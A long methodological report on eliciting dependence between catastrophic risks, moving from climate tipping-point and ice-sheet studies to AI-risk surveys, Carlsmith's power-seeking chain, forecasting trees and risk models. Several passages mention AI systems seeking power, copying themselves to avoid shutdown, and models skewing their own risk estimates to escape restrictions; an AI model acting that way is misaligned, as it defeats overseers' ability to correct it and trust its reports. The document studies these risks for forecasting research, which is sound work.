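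The analysts could choose from five families of copula, and some answers fitted none of them. One expert saw no link between runoff and accumulation in Greenland at the median but a strong one in the tail. These beliefs are consistent, because out of 1,000 futures, both quantities could exceed their medians in 250, as independence requires, and both could exceed their 95th percentiles in 35 of those. Each quantity exceeds its 95th percentile in 50 futures, so the probability that one does, given that the other does, would be 70%. But when the corresponding probability at the median was 50%, none of the five families could give more than 30% at the 95th percentile.

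Dependence among three quantities is harder still to elicit, because the first two links limit the third. The same expert thought discharge from Greenland was strongly linked to both runoff and accumulation. If "strong" means an 80% chance that one quantity exceeds its median when the other does, then runoff must exceed its median at least 60% of the time when accumulation does, and the expert's 50% is incoherent. If it means 75%, the figure the analysts aimed for with runoff, 50% is just possible. The best available model gave a 47% probability that runoff and discharge would both be extreme if one was, while the expert had said 70%. For another expert, the model made a link too strong, with 79% at the median instead of 61%.

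Kurowicka and colleagues accepted the closest fit in such cases. In a live session, the analyst could show the expert both figures and ask which answer to change. If the answers are coherent and the expert is sure of them, the analyst needs a more flexible model.

### How much dependence changed the estimates

With 5 °C of warming, the three ice sheets' separate 95th percentiles for sea-level rise in 2300 add up to 12.1 metres. This sum would be the 95th percentile for the total only if all three always reached their extremes together. The 95th percentile for the total is 9.7 metres with the links that the experts described, and 8.2 metres with no links.

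Kurowicka and colleagues compare the ice sheets' total contribution to sea-level rise for 2100 with and without dependence. These figures assume 5 °C of warming and leave out other sources, such as the expansion of seawater as it warms.

| Rise from the ice sheets by 2100 | Without dependence | With dependence |
|---|---|---|
| 5th percentile | 15 mm | 0 mm |
| Median | 483 mm | 436 mm |
| Mean | 589 mm | 587 mm |
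| 95th percentile | 1,484 mm | 1,654 mm |
| Chance of more than 2 metres | 1% | 4.8% |

Including dependence barely changes the mean, because the mean of a sum is the sum of the means whether or not the parts are linked. It makes a rise of more than 2 metres almost five times as likely and lowers the median slightly. An engineer designing a sea wall to have only a 1% chance of being too low for this melt would allow for 2 metres without dependence and about 2.6 metres with it.

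Some of this increase may not come from links the experts believed in. In the original study, the calculation without dependence averaged the experts' distributions for each process and then added the processes. The calculation with dependence added the processes for each expert and then averaged the totals. The spreads reported in the reanalysis are consistent with the same procedure. Adding first keeps a pessimist's high figures together, so disagreement between experts creates dependence, as it does when two-by-two tables are averaged. The two most heavily weighted experts gave mean rises of 789 mm and 431 mm, so the effect could be considerable. But the links clearly mattered too, because they raised the 95th percentile for seven of the eight weighted experts taken individually.

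The method of weighting experts affected the results at least as much as dependence did. The 95th percentile for 2100 was 1,728 mm with equal weights and no dependence, compared with 1,654 mm with performance weights and dependence. In an earlier pilot with 3 °C of warming, switching from equal to performance weights lowered the 95th percentile by 401 mm, while including dependence raised it by only 66 mm. The seed questions used to set the performance weights tested judgements of single quantities, and nobody tested whether the favoured experts were also good at judging dependence between quantities.

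### Which study is the better model for AI

The tipping-point study is closer to the problem of AI catastrophes. It concerned events that happen at most once, the order of the events mattered, and the experts had no comparable cases to learn from. An AI panel could copy its separate questions about direction and size, its ranges, and its option not to answer. The panel could also hold a major common cause fixed. The climate experts gave probabilities at three levels of warming, and AI experts could give theirs for slow, moderate and rapid progress. They should also judge the links between events at each level, which the climate experts did not do.

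The glaciologists could draw on the physics of ice, about 25 years of satellite records, and seed questions about real glaciers, advantages that AI experts lack. Their estimates are therefore better supported than AI experts' would be, and their study doesn't show that the same questions would work as well for AI. The tail question applies only to measurable quantities, such as the yearly losses from AI-assisted fraud and from attacks on computer networks, because a catastrophe that either happens or doesn't has no 95th percentile.

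For those quantities, an analyst should ask directly about extreme years. Fraud and network attacks might rise and fall separately in most years but both surge in a year when criminals obtain a much more capable model. Experts who studied only ordinary years would see little connection, and a government that relied on them would not prepare for both surging at once.

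## Conditional judgements about AI risk so far

Researchers have asked experts many conditional questions about AI, but few resemble those climate scientists answered about how each tipping event could change the chance of the next. The condition has usually been a warning sign, a policy or a step towards one catastrophe. No question in the surveys and forecasts described here covered the risk of one failure scenario if somebody solved another, though one came close.

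### Dividing a catastrophe into shares

In 2021, researchers sent a survey to 135 people who worked on AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. Respondents assumed that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, and divided 100% probability among five scenarios and "other scenarios". In three of the five, misaligned AI systems take control of the future. The other two are deliberate misuse of AI and war made worse by AI.

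The median answer was between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five scenarios and 20% for "other", but respondents disagreed strongly. Every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more, and 77% of respondents gave 5% or less to at least one of the five. The median total for the three takeover scenarios was 50%, although their separate medians add up to 37.5% at most, so adding up medians from such a survey gives the wrong total.

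Shares like these don't show how the scenarios depend on each other. Suppose an expert gives loss of control and misuse a 10% chance each and splits any overlap equally between them. Each scenario then gets a 50% share, whether the two never happen together or always do. The survey's organisers later listed the overlap between scenarios among its limitations, since a war and deliberate misuse can both happen in the same future.

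A scenario's share is also a poor guide to what solving it would achieve. In the earlier example of two hazards over fifty years, hazard A caused a third of the catastrophes, but making A impossible reduced the total risk by only 19%.

The condition was very broad. A catastrophe counted as "due to AI" if humanity could have avoided it by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. One reader pointed out that this includes a nuclear war that a well-aligned AI would have prevented. The organisers had intended to include such cases but admitted that respondents may not have realised it. Some respondents may therefore have considered only disasters caused by AI, while others also counted those that AI could have prevented.

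### Carlsmith's six steps

Also in 2021, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimated the risk from AI systems that seek power for themselves. His report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, breaks the argument into six steps, all of which would have to happen by 2070. He estimated the probability of each step given that all the earlier ones had happened.

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can feasibly build highly capable AI that makes plans and understands its strategic situation | 65% |
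| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| Building aligned versions is much harder than building misaligned ones that people still want to use | 40% |
| Some of these systems seek power in unintended ways and do enormous damage | 65% |
| The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| This loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5%. Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10%. Small changes to several steps can produce a shift this large. For instance, multiplying each of the first five probabilities by 1.15, which would raise 40% to 46%, doubles the product.

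Critics argue that multiplying a long chain of probabilities makes the total too low. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thinks AI is very likely to kill everyone, calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. His example is an August 2015 forecast in which Nate Silver listed six stages Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. Silver put Trump's chances at about 2%, roughly what six stages at 50% each would give. Trump won the nomination, but one result can't show that the method is biased, because events with a 2% chance sometimes happen.

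Yudkowsky's main complaint is that people who suppose the first steps have happened often fail to raise their probabilities for the later ones. For example, an expert might think there is an even chance that alignment is hard. If it is hard, each of six steps towards catastrophe has a 90% chance, and if it is easy, each has a 30% chance. Each step then has a standalone probability of 60%, but every step that happens is evidence that alignment is hard.

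| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Step 6 | All six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring the earlier steps | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 4.7% |
| Given the earlier steps | 60% | 75% | 84% | 88% | 89% | 90% | 26.6% |

An expert who forgets the condition gets a total that is almost six times too low. Chains can also omit other routes to the same catastrophe, and people may be reluctant to give any step a probability as high as 95%.

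If the expert has properly allowed for the earlier steps, the product is still the probability of that route, and the list shows which step two people disagree about. There is also evidence of a bias in the other direction, because forecasters in the Istanbul experiment described earlier rated a detailed story as more likely than one of its parts. They judged the story as a whole, whereas Carlsmith multiplied separate steps, so both biases could be real. Neither Silver's forecast nor the Istanbul experiment shows which is larger among AI experts.

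People on both sides of the AI risk debate argue that an outcome is less likely if it requires many things to happen. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, found that sceptics thought extinction would require many things to go wrong in a short time. One worried participant replied that "non-extinction looks conjunctive", meaning that survival requires many things to go right. If survival depended on six safeguards, and each had a 90% chance of holding given that the earlier ones held, all six would hold only 53% of the time.

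To check for consistency, an analyst can ask an expert to estimate the total risk directly, then through a chain of steps that leads to catastrophe, and then through a chain that leads to safety. If the three estimates of the risk are 20%, 5% and 47%, the expert has to reconsider some of the steps or add missing routes.

Carlsmith's chain covers only one failure. If alignment turned out to be easy, the third step would fail and the chain would no longer lead to catastrophe. But the chain has no step for what people might do with aligned systems, so it can't be used to estimate how much misuse risk would remain.

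### Asking experts which events would change their minds

For *Conditional Trees* (2024), a Forecasting Research Institute project that ran from May 2022 to October 2023, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters for about an hour each. They asked each person which events before 2100 would most change their estimate of the probability that AI would cause human extinction by then. A conditional tree is a simple Bayesian network in which each branch shows how an event would change the final probability. Interviewees learned the basics in about ten minutes.

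The team turned the interviews into 75 precise questions. After a quick screening, eight superforecasters and 11 experts considered a smaller set in more detail, although only four to six experts answered each question. On average, the experts gave extinction by 2100 a 16.8% chance and the superforecasters gave it 0.25%. The table shows the average factor by which each group would multiply its estimate if an event happened.

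| Event | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030, AI systems stop many people from voting, moving freely or using their money | 1.9 | 13.4 |
| By 2050, developers shut down an expensive AI system after it seeks power | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| By 2050, AI kills over a million people without anyone intending it, and the world's response does little to prevent a repeat | Not asked | 23.2 |
| By 2070, AI investment is high, alignment looks very hard and politicians pay too little attention | 4.2 | 1.3 |
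| By 2070, no aligned artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists | 1.5 | 0.8 |

Some of these averages are misleading. The 13.4 in the first row comes almost entirely from one superforecaster, who would raise the risk a hundredfold, from 0.1% to 10%. The other seven had an average factor of about one, meaning no change. The 13.4 is also mathematically impossible for the group as a whole, because the superforecasters gave the event a 16% chance on average, and learning that an event with that probability has happened can't multiply another probability by more than 6.25. Each person's answers can be coherent even if the averages are not, which is another reason to convert ratios into probabilities before averaging.

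The question about a million deaths links one AI catastrophe to another, but only for the case where the first one happened. The question about aligned AGI comes closest to measuring the risk that would remain if a problem were solved. The experts gave a 46% chance that no aligned AGI would exist by 2070. Applying their average factor to their average risk gives about a 25% chance of extinction without aligned AGI, which implies about 10% with it. This rough calculation uses averages across six people, and their individual answers might give a different result.

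Even an exact figure would not show how much risk remains once loss of control is solved. "No aligned AGI" is also true if nobody has built AGI at all, which may be why the superforecasters lowered their estimates. If one company has built an aligned system, another may still have a dangerous one. The remaining risk also combines misaligned AI, misuse and every other way AI could lead to extinction. Respondents also imagined learning whether aligned AGI existed, rather than somebody providing it. McCaslin and colleagues neither limited the trees to causal links nor asked interviewees whether the links were causal.

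The experts and superforecasters also found different questions informative. McCaslin and colleagues measured how much of a person's uncertainty about extinction the answer to each question would remove on average. The answer to the question about aligned AGI would remove almost 15% of the experts' uncertainty, more than any other answer, but only 0.4% of the superforecasters'. The superforecasters would learn more from questions about actual harm. With so few respondents, none of the differences between questions within either group was statistically significant.

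Even so, among questions that resolve by 2030, the superforecasters found those from the interviews nine times as informative, on average, as popular AI questions from forecasting websites. An analyst who is unsure which conditions to include in an elicitation could start with a few interviews like these.

### Sixteen combinations of four events

Seven of the superforecasters then judged every combination of four events, a rare kind of exercise in AI forecasting. The events were the AI restrictions on daily life, the power-seeking system, the million deaths, and a finding by experts that extinction-level pathogens were possible and would soon be practical to make. For each of the 16 combinations of these events happening or not, each person estimated its probability and the extinction risk if it occurred. The spreadsheet required the 16 probabilities to add up to 100% and displayed the total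 extinction risk that the answers implied.

Together, the answers implied a 0.94% chance of extinction. The risk rose to 6.2% if both the pathogen finding and the million deaths happened. It was 10.7 times the starting figure if all four events happened, and 0.3 times if none did.

An analyst who had only the separate factors from the earlier survey could not validly multiply them, because that would count shared causes, such as rapid AI progress, more than once. Multiplying the factors for all four events gives about 1,400, which would raise the superforecasters' original 0.25% probability of extinction to about 350%. The unusual answers behind the averages explain much of this absurd result, but multiplying would be a mistake even without them.

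The starting figure had risen from 0.25% partly because two people raised their estimates, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that recent events or the exercise itself may have caused these increases. They also averaged the probabilities of the combinations separately from the extinction risks, which can produce a total that nobody on the panel believes.

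The survey shows that practised forecasters can fill in a joint distribution for four events, though they needed a small spreadsheet and a lot of effort. The institute did not ask the experts to do this. The same format would work for four AI failure scenarios.

### A study of why experts disagree

In April and May 2023, the institute brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. Rosenberg and colleagues report that the worried group's median estimate of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding explains little of the gap between their estimates.

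Participants looked for cruxes, meaning developments by 2030 that would change their estimates of the risk of catastrophe. For the best 33, they estimated how likely each was and what the risk would be if it happened. One of the best cruxes was whether an organisation that tests AI models would find that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. On average, learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair from the two groups from 22.7 percentage points to only 21.5.

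The researchers used the law of total probability to calculate the risk if a crux failed to happen from participants' other answers, rather than asking for it directly. This saves time, but it's impossible to tell from the answers whether a participant had forgotten that the absence of a warning is also evidence. No one estimated the risk if several cruxes happened together, so the study can't show whether two warnings would be more alarming than one.

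One very informative crux for both groups was whether their peers would change their minds about AI by 2030. This condition matters only as evidence. If trusted colleagues became more worried, they would probably have learned something important, but persuading them to worry would not make AI more dangerous.

In a separate question, both groups estimated the chance that at least one of several very bad outcomes would happen in the next thousand years. The median was 40% in the worried group and 30% among the sceptics. The outcomes included extinction caused deliberately by AI, extinction caused accidentally by AI, and extinction through misuse. The researchers defined the outcomes as mutually exclusive, so the answers contain no information about how the failures depend on each other.

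The Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab* repository contains each participant's conditional forecasts under an alias, so readers can check whether a group's figure reflects a shared view or one unusual answer. Researchers who run other elicitations should publish their data this way.

### Capabilities, safeguards and policies since 2025

More recent studies have used conditions that bear more directly on decisions. In 2025, the institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters about the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI models matched a top team of virologists on a test of practical laboratory knowledge. The estimate fell to 0.4% if AI models had that capability but there were also stronger safeguards on the models and on orders of synthetic DNA.

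Most of the experts expected AI to reach this level only after 2030, but a later test showed that a model released in April 2025 already had. This doesn't mean the risk was already 1.5% in 2025, because experts who supposed that AI had passed the test may have pictured the early 2030s, with more capable AI in general and many more people using it. If so, part of the increase came from those other changes and not from the capability itself. An analyst can reduce this problem by giving the condition a date.

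The estimate with safeguards is closer to an imposed condition, because governments and companies can choose to adopt safeguards. It still concerns only one kind of catastrophe. Nobody estimated how the same safeguards would affect loss of control, although restricting who can use a powerful model might reduce both risks. The institute's 2026 survey, described at the start, asked for the risk under slow and rapid AI progress. Speed may be a common cause of several failures, but the survey's headline question combined all of them into one catastrophe.

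Saeri and colleagues asked 272 experts to judge each of 24 risks twice, first as if governments and organisations added no new safeguards, then as if they adopted "pragmatic mitigations". With the mitigations, the number of risks judged to have more than a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm by late 2030 fell from 18 to five. The five were dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and concentration of power. All 24 risks still had a chance above 5%.

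In that second case the measures apply to all 24 risks at once, so the results can't show whether reducing one risk would reduce another. One of the 24 is competition between AI developers, with a 16.6% chance of catastrophic harm if nobody acts. Saeri and colleagues define it as a race that leads developers to release unsafe systems, which makes it a cause of several other risks on the list. A follow-up survey could ask for the probabilities of the other 23 risks with and without the race. That would take 46 answers, far fewer than asking about every pair would.

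A recent paper makes a link between catastrophes part of its definition of existential risk. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates futures in which a civilisation-scale AI catastrophe happens from those in which humanity suffers a permanent loss without one, such as through gradual disempowerment. If C is the catastrophe, E is a permanent loss such as extinction, and Q is the chance of avoiding any such loss after the catastrophe, then

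P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E and not C)

Suppose the catastrophe has a 10% chance of happening, humanity avoids permanent loss after 80% of such catastrophes, and there is a 3% chance that permanent loss happens without one. The total risk of permanent loss is then 5%, made up of 2% after a catastrophe and 3% without one. Preventing the catastrophe would leave a risk of at least 3%, and possibly more, because some of the futures that would have included it could still end in gradual disempowerment. The paper also warns that when a permanent loss follows a catastrophe, the catastrophe's contribution still has to be explained.

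The table lists what respondents had to suppose in each study.

| Study | What they supposed | Type of condition |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 survey of scenarios | AI had caused an existential catastrophe | The outcome itself |
| Carlsmith's estimate | The earlier steps had happened | Steps in one failure |
| McCaslin and colleagues | One event, or a combination of four | Mostly warning signs, but also a first catastrophe and the lack of aligned AGI |
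| Rosenberg and colleagues | One of 33 developments had happened | Mostly warning signs |
| 2025 biological risk study | AI had a capability, with or without safeguards | A capability and a policy |
| 2026 survey of major AI risks | AI progress was slow or rapid | A possible common cause |
| Saeri and colleagues | New safeguards were absent or in place | A policy for all the risks |

### Risk models that treat their inputs as independent

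Risk models could supply some of the missing links, since they show how a catastrophe would happen. The research organisation SaferAI has developed one method, which Jackson and colleagues describe in their September 2026 report on a workshop of 22 experts. The modellers choose representative scenarios and divide each into three parts: how often somebody starts an attack, how likely the attack is to succeed at each step, and how much harm it does. They use past data to estimate the risk without AI.

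Experts then look at an AI model's scores on relevant tests and estimate how much the model would change each part. The modellers turn these estimates into probability distributions. A computer draws a value from each distribution, calculates the yearly harm, and repeats this many times to produce a range. SaferAI has applied the method to several kinds of cyberattack, in which AI could increase the number of attackers, the number of attacks each makes, the chance that each step succeeds, and the damage caused.

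Most current models draw these values independently, but Jackson and colleagues point out that an AI model that is good at one step of an attack is likely to be good at others. Suppose an attack has three steps, and the chance of success at each is equally likely to be 20% or 80%, depending on how capable AI turns out to be.

| | Steps drawn independently | Same capability at every step |
|---|---|---|
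| Average chance that the attack succeeds | 12.5% | 26% |
| Chance that attacks succeed more than half the time | 12.5% | 50% |

Assuming independence halves the estimated average risk in this example and makes the dangerous case, where more than half of attacks succeed, look a quarter as likely as it is. This error is much larger than the one independence usually causes in estimates of the chance of at least one catastrophe, because here every step has to succeed. A regulator who sets a limit on the risk of successful attacks could therefore approve a model that exceeds it.

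Bayesian networks can represent such links. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* uses one to estimate whether a threat has passed a level at which a regulator should act, for example by ordering an audit or a pause. The network shows how attacks and defences combine to produce the risk. It covers more of what drives the threat than SaferAI's method does, but describes particular attacks in less detail.

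A third method adapts the nuclear industry's risk assessments. It starts from a list of an AI system's features, including its capabilities, knowledge and access, because nobody has a complete list of the ways it could fail. Assessors trace paths forward from these features to possible harms, and backward from harms to the features that would make them possible. They assign each path to a broad band of risk and record their assumptions. Examining how features combine can reveal links that assessors would miss if they considered each scenario separately, but they can't convert a band such as "high" into a conditional probability without making another judgement.

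### Reasons to keep a model small

Modelling every dependence is also a poor solution, because each link between two inputs needs its own number, and Jackson and colleagues warn that this number may be so uncertain that adding it makes the estimate worse. The workshop's participants also doubted that the evidence could support very detailed models, which may look precise while depending heavily on guesses. The common-cause model described earlier is a good compromise, with AI capability driving every step.

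Participants generally expected the field to need several models instead of one. Different models might give different estimates of a risk's size but the same answer about which safeguard would reduce it most, which may be enough for a decision. However, models that all assume failure scenarios are independent can share the same error, so a matching result that depends on that assumption is weak evidence.

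Jackson and colleagues note that many current methods may give only a lower limit on the total risk, because each covers only selected scenarios. Adding up the results of several models would count some catastrophes twice, and multiplying their survival probabilities would assume independence. A better option is to give the models common inputs, such as AI capability or the quality of a developer's security, and on each run draw one value per input for all the models to use. The runs would then show how often two failures happen together. This would capture only the links that the common inputs create, so experts would still have to judge whether one failure triggers or prevents another.

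### Language models as stand-in experts

Because suitable experts are scarce and elicitation is slow, SaferAI has tried asking language models to play the part of experts. A model could answer several wordings of each question about every pair of risks in a long list, which no human panel would do.

Jackson and colleagues describe promising results in which language models produced coherent and plausible estimates for cybersecurity, and some of the models' risk estimates correlated highly with those of human experts or with known values. In other research, models produced useful starting estimates for statistical analyses, and experts could improve these estimates by adding knowledge in ordinary language. But researchers tested that method on structured prediction tasks, such as medical classification, where the right answers were available. Researchers have also found that models favour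 familiar contexts and disagree with one another.

A model's agreement with human experts is weaker evidence of its accuracy than it seems, because models learn from what experts have written and may repeat their mistakes. If most published risk analyses treat loss of control and misuse separately, a model may do so too.

Asking one model to play ten experts doesn't create ten independent opinions. If the errors of n experts are equally large and every pair has correlation r, averaging multiplies the typical error by

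√(r + (1 − r) / n)

Averaging the estimates of ten independent experts reduces the typical error by 68%. If the errors instead have a correlation of 0.8, which is plausible for ten characters played by the same model, averaging reduces the typical error by only 9%. Using models from several companies might help, although they learn from much of the same text.

The assessment is also circular, because the model is estimating a risk that systems like it would create. Jackson and colleagues worry that more capable models might recognise such an assessment and bias their answers. This concern is strongest for loss of control, since a model with the goal of avoiding restrictions could serve it by giving a low estimate. Policymakers may also trust a human panel more, even where the models forecast equally well.

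Language models are better as assistants than as panel members when eliciting dependence between AI failures. They can test the wording of questions before the session, suggest causes that link two scenarios, and identify pairs the experts should spend time on. The analyst can also compare the models' conditional probabilities with the panel's and ask the experts to explain large differences. The report should show the models' answers separately, since including them in the average would make the panel look larger than it is.

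### Belief and plausibility

Lohn (2026) argues in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), that ignorance dominates questions about AI catastrophe and that a single probability hides it. Lohn gives the example of a die with three visible faces, one with a star and two blank, and three unknown faces. Somebody who judges from the visible faces would put the probability of rolling a star at one third, but anywhere from one to four of the six faces could have a star.

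In this approach, belief is the strength of the evidence for an event, here 1/6. Plausibility is one minus the strength of the evidence against it, here 4/6. An expert can express both with three numbers that add up to one: certainty that the catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it will not (N), and ignorance (I).

- Belief = C
- Plausibility = C + I = 1 − N
- Probability = C / (C + N)

The same probability can therefore describe very different states of knowledge. An expert with C at 0.25, N at 0.75 and no ignorance gives a 25% probability, and so does one with C at 0.001, N at 0.003 and ignorance of 0.996. The second expert has so little evidence that a small discovery could change the estimate completely, which a policymaker would want to know.

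Lohn also shows that people can have equal belief in a catastrophe but give it different probabilities. Suppose a sceptic and a worried expert both set C at 0.0005, but the sceptic sets N at 0.4995 and the worried expert sets it at 0.0015. The sceptic's probability is then 0.1% and the worried expert's is 25%, although they disagree only about the evidence against catastrophe. This may explain the disagreement between the groups in the institute's studies, but nobody has asked them for these numbers. The groups' arguments suggest that they also disagreed about the evidence for catastrophe.

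The conversion to probability is a weak point. Lohn's formula leaves out ignorance (I), so it can give a probability of 25% for an expert who knows almost nothing. Another common method splits the ignorance equally between the two outcomes, which would give about 50% for the same expert. The choice of formula could therefore change a decision based on the probability.

Combining experts' judgements raises a similar problem. Suppose one expert is 15% certain of catastrophe, another is 20% certain, and both are otherwise ignorant. Lohn's method gives a combined belief of 1 − 0.85 × 0.80, or 32%, because it treats the experts as two independent sources of evidence. If both have read the same papers, the method counts the same evidence twice. For that case, Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling, which is closer to an average.

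Combining experts' judgements can give stranger results when they disagree about which of several catastrophes will happen. In an example based on one by the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh, one expert is 99% certain that the next AI catastrophe will be loss of control and gives 1% to accidental war. A second is 99% certain it will be misuse and also gives 1% to accidental war. Dempster's rule, the best-known way to combine their judgements, discards everything on which they conflict and rescales the rest. It therefore gives complete certainty of accidental war, which both experts thought very unlikely. Yager's rule avoids this by counting the conflict as ignorance, but the result is then 99.99% ignorance. Lohn acknowledges that such methods can produce paradoxes and that no rule is always best.

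Lohn applies belief and plausibility to one catastrophe at a time. With two scenarios, there are four possible outcomes, and evidence might support any group of them, such as "at least one of the two happens". A full description needs 14 numbers, compared with three for ordinary probabilities. With three scenarios, it needs 254 instead of seven. Few experts could supply that many numbers, so using belief and plausibility would make it harder to elicit dependence in full.

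The tipping-point study's lower and upper probabilities express much of the same uncertainty with only two numbers per question. An analyst can use Lohn's questions without the rest of the method. After an expert gives a probability range for misuse if somebody prevents loss of control, the analyst can ask how strong the evidence is that preventing loss of control would make misuse less likely, and how strong the evidence is that it would not. If the expert answers "very weak" to both, that is a good reason to keep the range wide.
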